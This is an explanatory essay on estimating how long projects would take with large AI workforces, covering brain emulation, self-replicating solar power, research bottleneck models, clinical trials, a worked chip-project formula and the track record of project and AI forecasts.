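*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, comes close to carrying out Epoch AI's three steps. It estimates how long it would take to make a working computer copy of a particular person's brain if superintelligent AI arrived tomorrow. The author used Anthropic's model Claude extensively for the rough calculations and the writing, and credits the appendices to Claude. The news aggregator PulseAugur gives the author's username as djbinder, so the author is probably Damon Binder, who also made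 the solar estimate.

In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons estimates that without advanced AI, the first human brain emulation might arrive in the late 2040s, but could take 20 to 50 years longer. The project needs a map of which of the brain's 86 billion neurons connect to which, and how strongly. It also needs the rules for how neurons respond to signals and change as the brain learns.

Advanced AI would greatly reduce the work of mapping a brain. Software has to trace each neuron through a huge number of images, and in one sample of human brain tissue, experts spent over 3.5 hours per neuron correcting its mistakes. At that rate, a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours, or 150 million worker-years of 2,000 hours. Steinhardt's imagined workforce, with the output of 9 million people who never stop, would need almost four years to make the corrections this way. The saving therefore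 has to come mainly from better software, and the software is already improving. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain could take 17 years and that human proofreading would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks the whole mouse map could take about five years and cost $100 million, partly because a Google tool can do the proofreading. For a human brain, the post's figures imply that a fast tracing method would need about 30 years of computing on one H100 chip, or 12 days on 1,000 chips.

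AI could also design the experiments and the microscopes. The physical work that remains falls into three stages:

| Stage | Estimated months | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the neurons' rules | 3–12 | Growing two to four batches of neurons and experimenting on them |
| Test the method on mice | 2–4 | Scanning a mouse brain, comparing the emulation with a mouse's behaviour and correcting mistakes |
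| Scan the human brain | 2–4 | Preparing the tissue, imaging it and reconstructing the map |

The stages mostly have to happen in this order. The mouse test means little until researchers know the rules. They would want it to succeed before they scanned a person, because scanning destroys the brain. The author concludes that the project would take about six months at the very best and could easily take more than 12.

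The lowest figures in the table add up to 7 months and the highest to 20. Six months is possible only if some of the work overlaps, and the author mentions elsewhere that mouse scanning can run alongside the work on the rules.

### Testing the brain estimate

The growth of neurons is a natural wait, but the estimate probably includes it too many times. It assumes that each batch can start growing only after the previous batch has given its results. A laboratory could instead start a new batch every week and decide what to do with each one once it had matured. Only the first batch would then delay the project, unless the results called for a kind of neuron that nobody had started growing. If the experiments themselves took about a month, this stage might last two to four months.

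The number of experiments is much less certain. Researchers have not learned the full rules for even one type of neuron. A million measurements would cost roughly $100 million, and 100 million measurements would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Detailed computer simulations could replace some of the measurements, but each simulated measurement currently costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one. The author expects AI to make the simulations cheaper, though researchers would still need at least one batch of real neurons to check the results.

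The time needed to scan the human brain depends mostly on the equipment available. The proposed method swells the tissue in a gel until light microscopes can see the connections between neurons. By one estimate, this would take 16,000 microscope-years, so 16,000 microscopes would finish the scan in a year and 64,000 would finish it in three months. The parts for each microscope would cost $50,000 to $100,000, or $3.2 billion to $6.4 billion for 64,000. Companies make only a few hundred such research microscopes a year, so the project would have to build most of an industry during the first two stages. A three-month scan would also need about 4,000 to 8,000 laboratory workers, who could be people if robots were not ready.

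The figure of 16,000 assumes a microscope that does not exist yet. With the best current method, one microscope images about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, so a human brain would take 900,000 microscope-years. The figure comes from dividing this by 56, because another type of microscope records images 56 times faster, but that type cannot yet show fine enough detail. If engineers could not combine that speed with the detail needed, 64,000 microscopes would take 14 years. Mapping would also take longer if the map had to show many kinds of protein, since each round of staining reveals only four to six.

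The author expects chemical preparation to take at least several weeks, however many microscopes there are, but the appendix does not support this. Workers would cut the brain into 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre, and the listed steps for embedding, expanding and staining a block add up to about 34 hours. The appendix then allows 6.5 hours for imaging, but the slower microscope took that long to image a thousandth of a block. The faster type would need almost five days for a whole block, so each block would take about six days from cutting to finished image. The author may be including the time needed to preserve the whole brain chemically before cutting, which the appendix leaves out. If not, chemical preparation sets a minimum of days, and any further time depends on the number of microscopes.

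The mouse tests are harder to shorten because their length depends on what goes wrong. With 500 microscopes of the faster type, imaging a mouse brain could take five days. A rich project could scan dozens of mice at once, each prepared differently. But if the emulated mouse behaved oddly, researchers would have to find out whether the scan had missed something or the rules were wrong, and then try again. A cautious team might also test the method on monkeys.

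The estimate includes no time for checking the human emulation. Slightly wrong rules might change a person's learning and emotions as a long course of drugs would, and the changes could take months to show. The author expects an emulation to run at up to five times real speed, so observing one year of its life would take at least ten weeks.

It may also be impossible to emulate a human brain. Gizmodo's *Could this AI simulated brain lead to human mind uploading?* reports that the neuroscientist Karl Friston thinks a computer will never fully simulate one because its connections are always changing. However, a superintelligent system might find a faster way to scan a brain. The author doubts this because any method has to extract petabytes of detail from the tissue, but says they haven't looked very hard for alternatives.

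Growing neurons in overlapping batches could bring the best case below six months. A year or more seems a better central guess, because the microscopes, the rules and the mouse emulation would all have to work, and nobody has achieved any of them yet. A year would be roughly 20 times faster than Schons's forecast. Part of that speed-up would come from money, since fewer than 500 people work on brain emulation today and the six-month case assumes about $10 billion of equipment.

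### Solar power that builds more solar power

How long projects wait for equipment depends on how quickly industry can grow. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder estimates how fast a solar power system could double in size if robot labour were abundant. He, too, had help from Claude, including with the design.

The calculation starts from the energy payback time, which is how long a power system must run to produce the energy used to build it. A panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day has a payback time of ten days. The payback time is about a year for today's large solar installations and 10.4 days for Binder's design, including storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines. The design's payback time is short mainly because it uses very little material, with panels built to last one year instead of 25. It also relies on perovskite tandem solar cells, which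 manufacturers do not yet produce at scale.

If payback were the only limit, the system could double about every 7 days (10.4 × ln 2). But robots also have to build the factories that make the panels and power lines. In a fast-growing system most factories are new, so the energy used to build them is spread over little output. Binder's figures give

growth rate × (10.4 + 154 × growth rate) = 1

where the growth rate is per day and the 154 accounts for the factories. The solution is about 0.054 a day, which means doubling every 13 days. The time needed to process materials and build the factories raises this to 16 days. Across four designs, with and without storage and long power lines, the shortest possible doubling time ranges from 9 to 23 days.

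These figures are limits for the energy system alone, and other industries may be slower. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips might hold growth back more, because they need longer supply chains. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he uses government data on what each of 402 US industries buys from the others, and finds that a fully automated economy using today's methods could double about once a year. That figure assumes the economy already has its robots. If growth starts from today's economy, he expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again.

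Raising the world's power supply from 18 to 100 terawatts takes about two and a half doublings. That would take 40 days at Binder's doubling time of 16 days, or two and a half years at one doubling a year. Starting from today, however, the first two doublings alone would take six years. At around 100 terawatts, his solar design would also exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium, although seawater could supply more iodine and other designs might avoid caesium.

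An Effective Altruism Forum user who shared Moorhouse's (2026) podcast interview with Binder thought Binder's analyses showed that such growth is possible but showed very little about how likely it is. Much depends on how soon robots become plentiful. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked 24 hours a day in place of a person paid $30 an hour, and he expects factories to be making tens of millions of robots within a few years of human-level AI.

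The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects robots to take much longer. In a debate with Cotra (*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*), he estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to 100 million or more affordable, repairable robots. He mentions a company whose delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago but still haven't. He also thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because much of what the staff know is not written down. Cotra replies that today's robots are probably limited more by poor control than by poor bodies, and that AI systems could learn unwritten skills through on-the-job training or trial and error.

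Lee's delivery robots are weak evidence about a boom in which a robot repays its cost in weeks, because he says the company's margins were thin. His point about repairs is stronger. If a robot's elbow motor fails after a week, as in his example, the robot will not last the six weeks it needs to pay for itself unless the repair is cheap.

People could do some of the physical work at first. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes a first stage of growth in which AI systems direct human workers, before robots replace them. Forethought expects physical growth to start later and go more slowly than the rapid improvement of AI, though the amount of physical labour might eventually double in days or weeks.

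### Why some fields would speed up more than others

Few technologies have estimates this detailed. For research in general, the economist Benjamin Jones offers a simpler model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). In his model, the effect of AI depends on what share of the tasks it can do, how productive it is at them and how severely the slowest tasks limit overall progress.

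The parameter θ sets the strength of these bottlenecks. Jones mostly uses −1, which makes progress follow the harmonic mean of the output of all tasks. With two equally important tasks, unlimited output on one then only doubles progress. Earlier research by Ahmadpoor and Jones found values of about −1 for the typical scientific or technical field, but it compared teams with different people, so it is only indirect evidence about machines.

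When θ is −1 and AI is infinitely productive at its tasks, the model reduces to

speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of spending on tasks that AI does not improve)²

The table shows this result for four cases, and the model's results for smaller productivity gains. Its figures assume that a third of research spending goes on machines and materials, and that machines already do half of all tasks.

| Tasks that AI improves or takes over | Share of spending on other tasks | Productivity 10× | Productivity 100× | Unlimited productivity |
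|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of what machines do now | 5/6 | 1.3× | 1.4× | 1.44× |
| Everything machines do now | 2/3 | 1.7× | 2.0× | 2.25× |
| The same, plus 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 2.5× | 3.4× | 4× |
| The same, plus 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 14× | 59× | 225× |

The share of research tasks an AI can do matters more than how productive it is at each one. An AI that takes over 90 percent of human tasks with a tenfold gain in productivity speeds up research more than one that takes over 25 percent with unlimited productivity. Jones therefore expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is thinking, and perhaps only modest ones in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large share of the work. He gives the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that made predicting the shapes of proteins vastly faster but did not speed up drug design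 as a whole by much.

These figures measure progress per dollar, so they can overstate how much calendar time AI saves. The formula squares the share because AI both completes its own tasks almost instantly, as in Amdahl's law, and frees money for the remaining tasks. The extra money helps if those tasks are slow because laboratories lack equipment, but not if they are natural waits. In that case the speed-up is only 1 divided by the share, so the 4-fold gain in the table falls to 2-fold and the 225-fold gain falls to 15-fold.

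However, Jones's calculations assume a fixed list of tasks. Capable AI researchers might replace some experiments with simulations, or answer the same question with fewer experiments. In the brain estimate, for example, accurate simulations of neurons would remove the need for most of the laboratory batches.

### Medicine and clinical trials

Amodei is more optimistic about fields that depend on experiments. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he forecasts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He argues that much of the progress in these fields comes from a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, that let scientists measure or change living things in new ways. He thinks people could have made many of these discoveries years earlier, and that large numbers of very able AI researchers could make them at least ten times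 as often. He expects the progress to take 5 to 10 years rather than one because experiments on cells, animals and people take time.

In the same essay, Amodei asks what else becomes scarce when intelligence is plentiful, and Jones takes up that question. With θ at −1, Jones's model gives a tenfold speed-up only if AI takes over about half of the tasks that human researchers now do. If computers cannot do more than half of them, even millions of AI geniuses would not produce that speed-up. The AI systems Amodei describes would also direct laboratory work by robots and people, so he and Jones disagree partly about how much of that work counts as automated.

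Clinical trials are harder to speed up, because patients' bodies take time to respond to treatment. Amodei argues that trials are slow partly because many drugs hardly work, so it takes a large trial to detect any benefit. He points to the Covid-19 vaccines, which worked very well and won approval in under a year.

Statistics supports part of this argument. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect. Suppose a trial needs 900 patients, hospitals recruit 50 a month and doctors follow each patient for a year. Recruitment takes 18 months and following the last patient takes another 12, so the trial takes 30 months. A drug with three times the effect would need only 100 patients, which would cut recruitment to 2 months and the trial to 14.

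Paying for nine times as many hospitals to recruit patients could save the same amount of time for the weaker drug. But neither a better drug nor more hospitals would shorten the year of follow-up. Researchers could avoid that wait if an early sign, such as a blood test result, reliably predicted the later outcome. They would first have to show that it did, and regulators would have to accept it as evidence. Regulators could also save time by reviewing results as they came in, or by letting stages of testing overlap.

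Smaller trials are more likely to miss rare side effects, even if the drug works well. If a side effect harms one patient in a thousand, a trial that gives the drug to 900 people has a 59 percent chance of including at least one case, while a trial that gives it to 100 has about a 10 percent chance. A regulator who accepted the smaller trial would have to find rare harms after doctors had started prescribing the drug.

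The length of trials matters most when researchers need the result of one to design the next. People could run 40 trials of 30 months each, one after another, in a century, while AI researchers could run eight trials of 14 months each in ten years. Amodei's forecast therefore requires medicine to depend less on long series of human trials than it does now, or researchers to learn about five times as much from each round. They could test many drugs at once, and choose better ones using animals, lab-grown tissue or simulations. This would help most with diseases in which a treatment works within weeks or months. A trial could not directly show within the decade that a drug prevents dementia 20 years later, so the drug's approval would depend on finding an early sign that doctors could trust.

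## How is a complete estimate made, and which assumptions matter most?

Suppose 100 people would need ten years to develop a new computer chip and its software. An AI company instead gives the job to 10,000 copies of a model, each working 50 times as fast as a person. If the work could be divided perfectly among 100 times as many workers, the project would go 5,000 times faster and take 17.5 hours. A parallel exponent of 0.4, near the low end of the usual range, cuts the speed-up to 50 × 100^0.4, or about 315, and the project takes 11.6 days. Neither estimate includes time for extra mistakes or the months a factory needs to make the sample chips.

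### From ten years to one

The first step in a complete estimate is to define the finished product, as Epoch AI recommends. In this invented project, the work ends when sample chips run an agreed set of programs at an agreed speed. If it ended when a million customers owned the chip, the estimate would also have to cover mass production.

The forecaster then estimates how long the project would take people, preferably from completed projects of the same kind, because plans often underestimate the time needed. The estimate depends on the size of the human team as well as the total amount of work. For example, if 1,000 people would do 1,000 worker-years of work in one year, replacing them with 10,000 AI copies enlarges the workforce only tenfold.

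The forecaster next separates waiting from work. Say the factory takes six months to make each batch of sample chips, and people would need two batches, the second to correct faults in the first. The ten years consist of one year of fixed waiting and nine years of work. The forecaster should also list waits that would not have delayed people. A test machine that takes 18 months to arrive makes no difference to a team that spends years on the design, but AI workers who finish the design in weeks would have to wait for the machine.

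The speed multiplier of 50 applies only to the nine years of work, which it cuts to 66 days. Here the multiplier is a ratio of calendar times, so it already includes nights and weekends. Using it also assumes that the design software and simulations keep up with the workers. With a parallel exponent of 0.4, a workforce 100 times larger makes the work 100^0.4, or 6.3, times faster, which leaves 10.4 days.

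Then the forecaster adds rework. Figures from completed projects already include the mistakes people make, so this step should cover only the additional mistakes and checking that come with AI workers. If they double the work, it takes 20.8 days. Adding the waiting time back gives the full formula:

calendar time = waiting time + (human time for the work × rework factor) ÷ (speed multiplier × growth in workforce^λ)

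365 + (3,285 × 2) ÷ (50 × 100^0.4) ≈ 386 days

The chip is ready in one year and three weeks, about 9.5 times faster than people would finish it. As long as the two batches take a year, no workforce could make the project more than ten times faster.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the others as they were. The last column shows how long the project would take if the factory delivered its chips instantly.

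| Assumption | Total time | Change | Time with no waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 386 days | – | 21 days |
| Speed multiplier of 100 | 375 days | −10 days | 10 days |
| Speed multiplier of 10 | 469 days | +83 days | 104 days |
| 100,000 copies | 373 days | −13 days | 8 days |
| 1,000 copies | 417 days | +31 days | 52 days |
| λ of 0.75 | 369 days | −17 days | 4 days |
| λ of 0.2 | 417 days | +31 days | 52 days |
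| No extra rework | 375 days | −10 days | 10 days |
| One batch of chips | 203 days | −6 months | 21 days |
| Three batches of chips | 568 days | +6 months | 21 days |

Doubling the speed of every AI worker saves ten days, while avoiding the second batch of chips saves six months. The work would take longer than the waiting only if the waiting time fell below three weeks, which is less than 1 percent of the original ten years.

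If a project involves no waiting, the speed multiplier and the parallel exponent, λ, matter most. A tenfold error in the multiplier changes the answer tenfold, and raising λ from 0.2 to 0.75 changes it almost thirteenfold. The number of copies matters less, since going from 1,000 to 100,000 makes the project only about six times faster when λ is 0.4.

The exponent λ matters even more in a larger workforce. With 10,000 copies, the estimates for λ = 0.4 and λ = 0.75 differ fivefold. With a million copies, they differ 25-fold (3.3 days and about three hours). A forecast for a software project that needs no physical tests can therefore be wrong by a large factor even if the forecaster knows exactly how many copies will run.

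### Common errors

Some published figures may already include round-the-clock work, which makes it easy to count twice. OpenAI's research staff logged 3.14 agent-workdays for every eight-hour human shift in mid-August, according to the investor Tunguz (2026), who asks whether the gain is just AI working 24 hours a day while people work eight. If so, a forecaster who treated 3.14 as a speed multiplier and then multiplied by 3 for night work would count the nights twice. The figure may not measure speed, because the typical researcher ran four agents in parallel. In the chip project, multiplying the factor of 50 by another 4.4 to convert working hours into calendar hours would wrongly cut the estimate from 21 days to 5.

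Another error is to apply an average exponent far outside the range it came from. In the discussion under *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, Greenblatt said he used 0.4 because it was about the harshest penalty he had heard of, and he believed it came from studies of software engineering. Such studies provide little evidence about 10,000 workers. If λ were 0.4 up to 1,000 copies and 0.2 from there to 10,000, the work on the chip would take 33 days instead of 21.

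Forecasters can also go wrong by treating today's waits as permanent. The factory might sell a faster service, or the company might pay to go first in the queue. AI workers could also reduce the chance of needing a second batch. Suppose each batch has a 50 percent chance of working, so the project needs two on average. If thorough simulation raised the chance to 80 percent, the average would fall to 1.25 batches and the expected wait would fall from twelve months to seven and a half. That would save far more time than doubling the workers' speed.

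Projects would also vary widely around the average of two batches and a one-year wait. With a 50 percent chance of success per batch, half would need only one batch and wait six months, but one in eight would need at least four and wait two years or more.

Multiplying best guesses together also hides the spread in how long the work could take. Suppose the forecaster is 80 percent sure of each of three ranges: 17 to 150 for the speed multiplier, 0.25 to 0.55 for λ and 1.3 to 3 for the rework factor. Ranges this wide are reasonable, because estimates of how much AI sped up Anthropic's staff in spring 2026 ran from Redwood Research's 1.55 to the staff's own 4. The middle values give 21 days. If the three errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the work has an 80 percent chance of taking between 5 and 81 days. The average is higher, at 37 days, because the slow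 cases add more time than the fast ones save. Combining the three most pessimistic values would give six months, but all three are unlikely to be that bad at once.

Forecasters usually combine the ranges for their inputs by simulation, drawing a value for each input thousands of times and recording the results. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, does this for the pace of AI progress. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), one of its forecasters also gave each simulation a 25 percent chance of requiring at least six months between automated coding and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work. This minimum allows for sequential steps that nobody has thought of yet. A recent example was the time needed to retrain AI systems with new methods, which the group's model had left out.

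### How project estimates have fared

Of more than 16,000 large projects in the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg's data, 91.5 percent went over budget, over schedule or both, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*. That figure counts small overruns as well as large ones, so a forecaster can't use it to work out how much time to add.

The consultancy Oxford Global Projects gives more useful figures in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), a report for the UK Department for Transport. It compares each project's actual duration with the estimate at the time of the decision to build. The averages exclude the highest and lowest 5 percent of values.

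| Type of project | Number | Median delay | Average delay | Delay that one project in five exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 133 | 20% | 28% | 61% |
| Roads | 340 | 11% | 20% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 54 | 4% | 17% | 40% |
| Buildings | 112 | 5% | 32% | 68% |
| IT | 1,318 | 0% | 28% | 58% |

The typical IT project finished on time, but long delays on the late ones brought the average delay to 28 percent. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, found the same pattern in costs. Among 4,677 IT projects, the median project cost exactly what its planners expected, while the average was 1.8 times the expected cost. In the worst case, a software job budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000.

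Flyvbjerg and colleagues also had schedules for 962 projects. The delays fitted a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. The fitted curve implies that, of the projects more than 8 percent late, about 24 percent took over twice as long as planned and 3 percent took over five times as long. Actual delays may be worse, because the data omit cancelled projects and came partly from firms willing to share them.

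The researchers think linked components cause the extreme cases, because a problem in one part forces changes in the parts that depend on it. To test this, they simulated 5,000 projects with 300 components each. In each project, one random component overran, and the overrun spread to everything connected to it. The resulting overruns followed a power law, although the initial overruns did not. The simulation passed each overrun on at full size, which probably exaggerates the effect, so it shows only that the mechanism could produce the pattern. An AI workforce would face the same risk if thousands of copies built on one faulty part before anyone tested it.

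In other fields too, a few projects account for a large share of the overruns. Three of the 53 NASA projects in GAO's *NASA* (2025) accounted for almost half of the total cost overruns since 2009. In GAO's *NASA* (2026), only two of 18 projects in development had new delays, totalling two months. Delays also vary by type of project. Hurley, writing for Boston University, describes a study of 662 energy projects that finished almost two years late on average. Nuclear plants had the longest delays, while solar farms and transmission lines often finished early.

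Some researchers think the general picture is too gloomy. Chapman (2024), in *Project delivery performance*, examined all 138 major road schemes that England's highways agency completed between 2001 and 2016. The typical scheme cost 2.4 percent more than its budget, and 42 percent of schemes cost no more than planned. In the second half of the period, the typical scheme cost 6 percent less than its budget. Chapman also criticises Flyvbjerg's work for relying on databases that other researchers cannot check. The English figures cover costs but not delays, and an experienced agency building one kind of road is a much easier case than a team developing a new technology.

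### Comparison with past projects

Planners can correct for overruns with reference class forecasting. They collect similar past projects, work out how far each one missed its estimate, and place the new project within the distribution of those errors. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) calls this taking an "outside view". Planners do this without trying to predict specific problems.

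According to *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), this moves the planners' best guess towards the average of past projects and widens their range. For a rail project estimated at £4 billion, planners would add £1.6 billion for an even chance of staying within budget, or £2.7 billion to cut the risk of an overrun to 10 percent.

The UK made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that the average overrun fell from 38 to 5 percent. The estimates became much more accurate, which is what a forecaster needs. The projects did not necessarily become cheaper, because the method raises the budget and people may spend the extra money because it is there.

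There are no past projects by 10,000 AI workers to compare with, so a forecaster can't apply reference class forecasting to the finished estimate. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) says that the method assumes a new project will do no better or worse than past ones, and that planners should assume otherwise only with strong evidence. In the chip project, there may be strong evidence that the AI workers will be faster, but there is none that the factory will meet its deadlines more reliably than before. The forecaster can therefore use past projects to correct the ten-year human estimate and the waiting time, and estimate the effect of AI separately. A 28 percent overrun, the average for IT projects, would add 6 days to the work and 102 days to the wait.

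### How AI forecasts have fared

Forecasts of AI progress, by contrast, have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

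Todd's own forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress on two benchmarks. He expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, but it scored 94 percent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he forecast 23 percent by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53 percent a year earlier. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

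Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he forecast a pace about halfway between the faster trend and the older one, but the faster trend continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. They follow a curve on which going from 10 to 20 percent is as big a step as going from 2 to 4 percent, so a score that has just doubled from a low level may soon double again.

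A few forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. Todd found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. In February, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that actual progress was about 65 percent as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario. By August, the group's estimate was 70 to 90 percent. At 75 percent, progress that the scenario expects in 12 months takes 16 months. Todd still counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

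In 2020 Cotra forecast when AI would reach human-level abilities, using a simple division much like the one for elapsed time. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, and then when developers would have that much. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most of her assumptions held up well, but her central date, in the 2050s, now looks about 20 years too late.

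### Why the errors run in opposite directions

Part of the explanation is probably that a project finishes when its last part is ready, while AI reaches a milestone as soon as one of many attempts succeeds. If a project has ten independent parts and each has a 90 percent chance of being ready on time, the chance that all ten are ready is 35 percent. If ten laboratories each have an independent 10 percent chance of reaching a milestone by a certain date, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 percent. People who judge by the typical part or the typical laboratory will predict too early a date for the project and too late a date for the milestone.

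Forecasters' incentives also differ. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) explains overruns partly by honest optimism and partly by planners who understate costs to win approval. Unlike superforecasters, AI company leaders may gain from promising an early date, which could be why their forecasts erred in the same direction as those of project planners.

TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* describes a paper in which Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui reject delusion and deception as explanations for overruns, saying there is little evidence for them. They contrast that explanation with the view that overruns come from changes to a project between its first outline and its completion. If such changes are the cause, a forecaster can avoid some of the error by defining the finished product precisely and sticking to the definition.

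The two records also measure different things. Most of the forecasts Todd scored concern what AI can do or how much it earns. Forecasts about its effects on the wider world have not been too low in the same way. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees there has been none. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania likewise argues that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were right, but the disruption others predicted has not arrived.

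An estimate of elapsed time combines forecasts of AI workers' abilities and of waiting times. Todd's results are a reason to expect faster and more capable AI workers than today's trends seem to imply, but the record of large projects suggests that waits will be longer than planned. If the AI workers in the chip project were twice as fast as assumed but each batch of chips took 28 percent longer, the project would take 478 days, three months longer than the original estimate.
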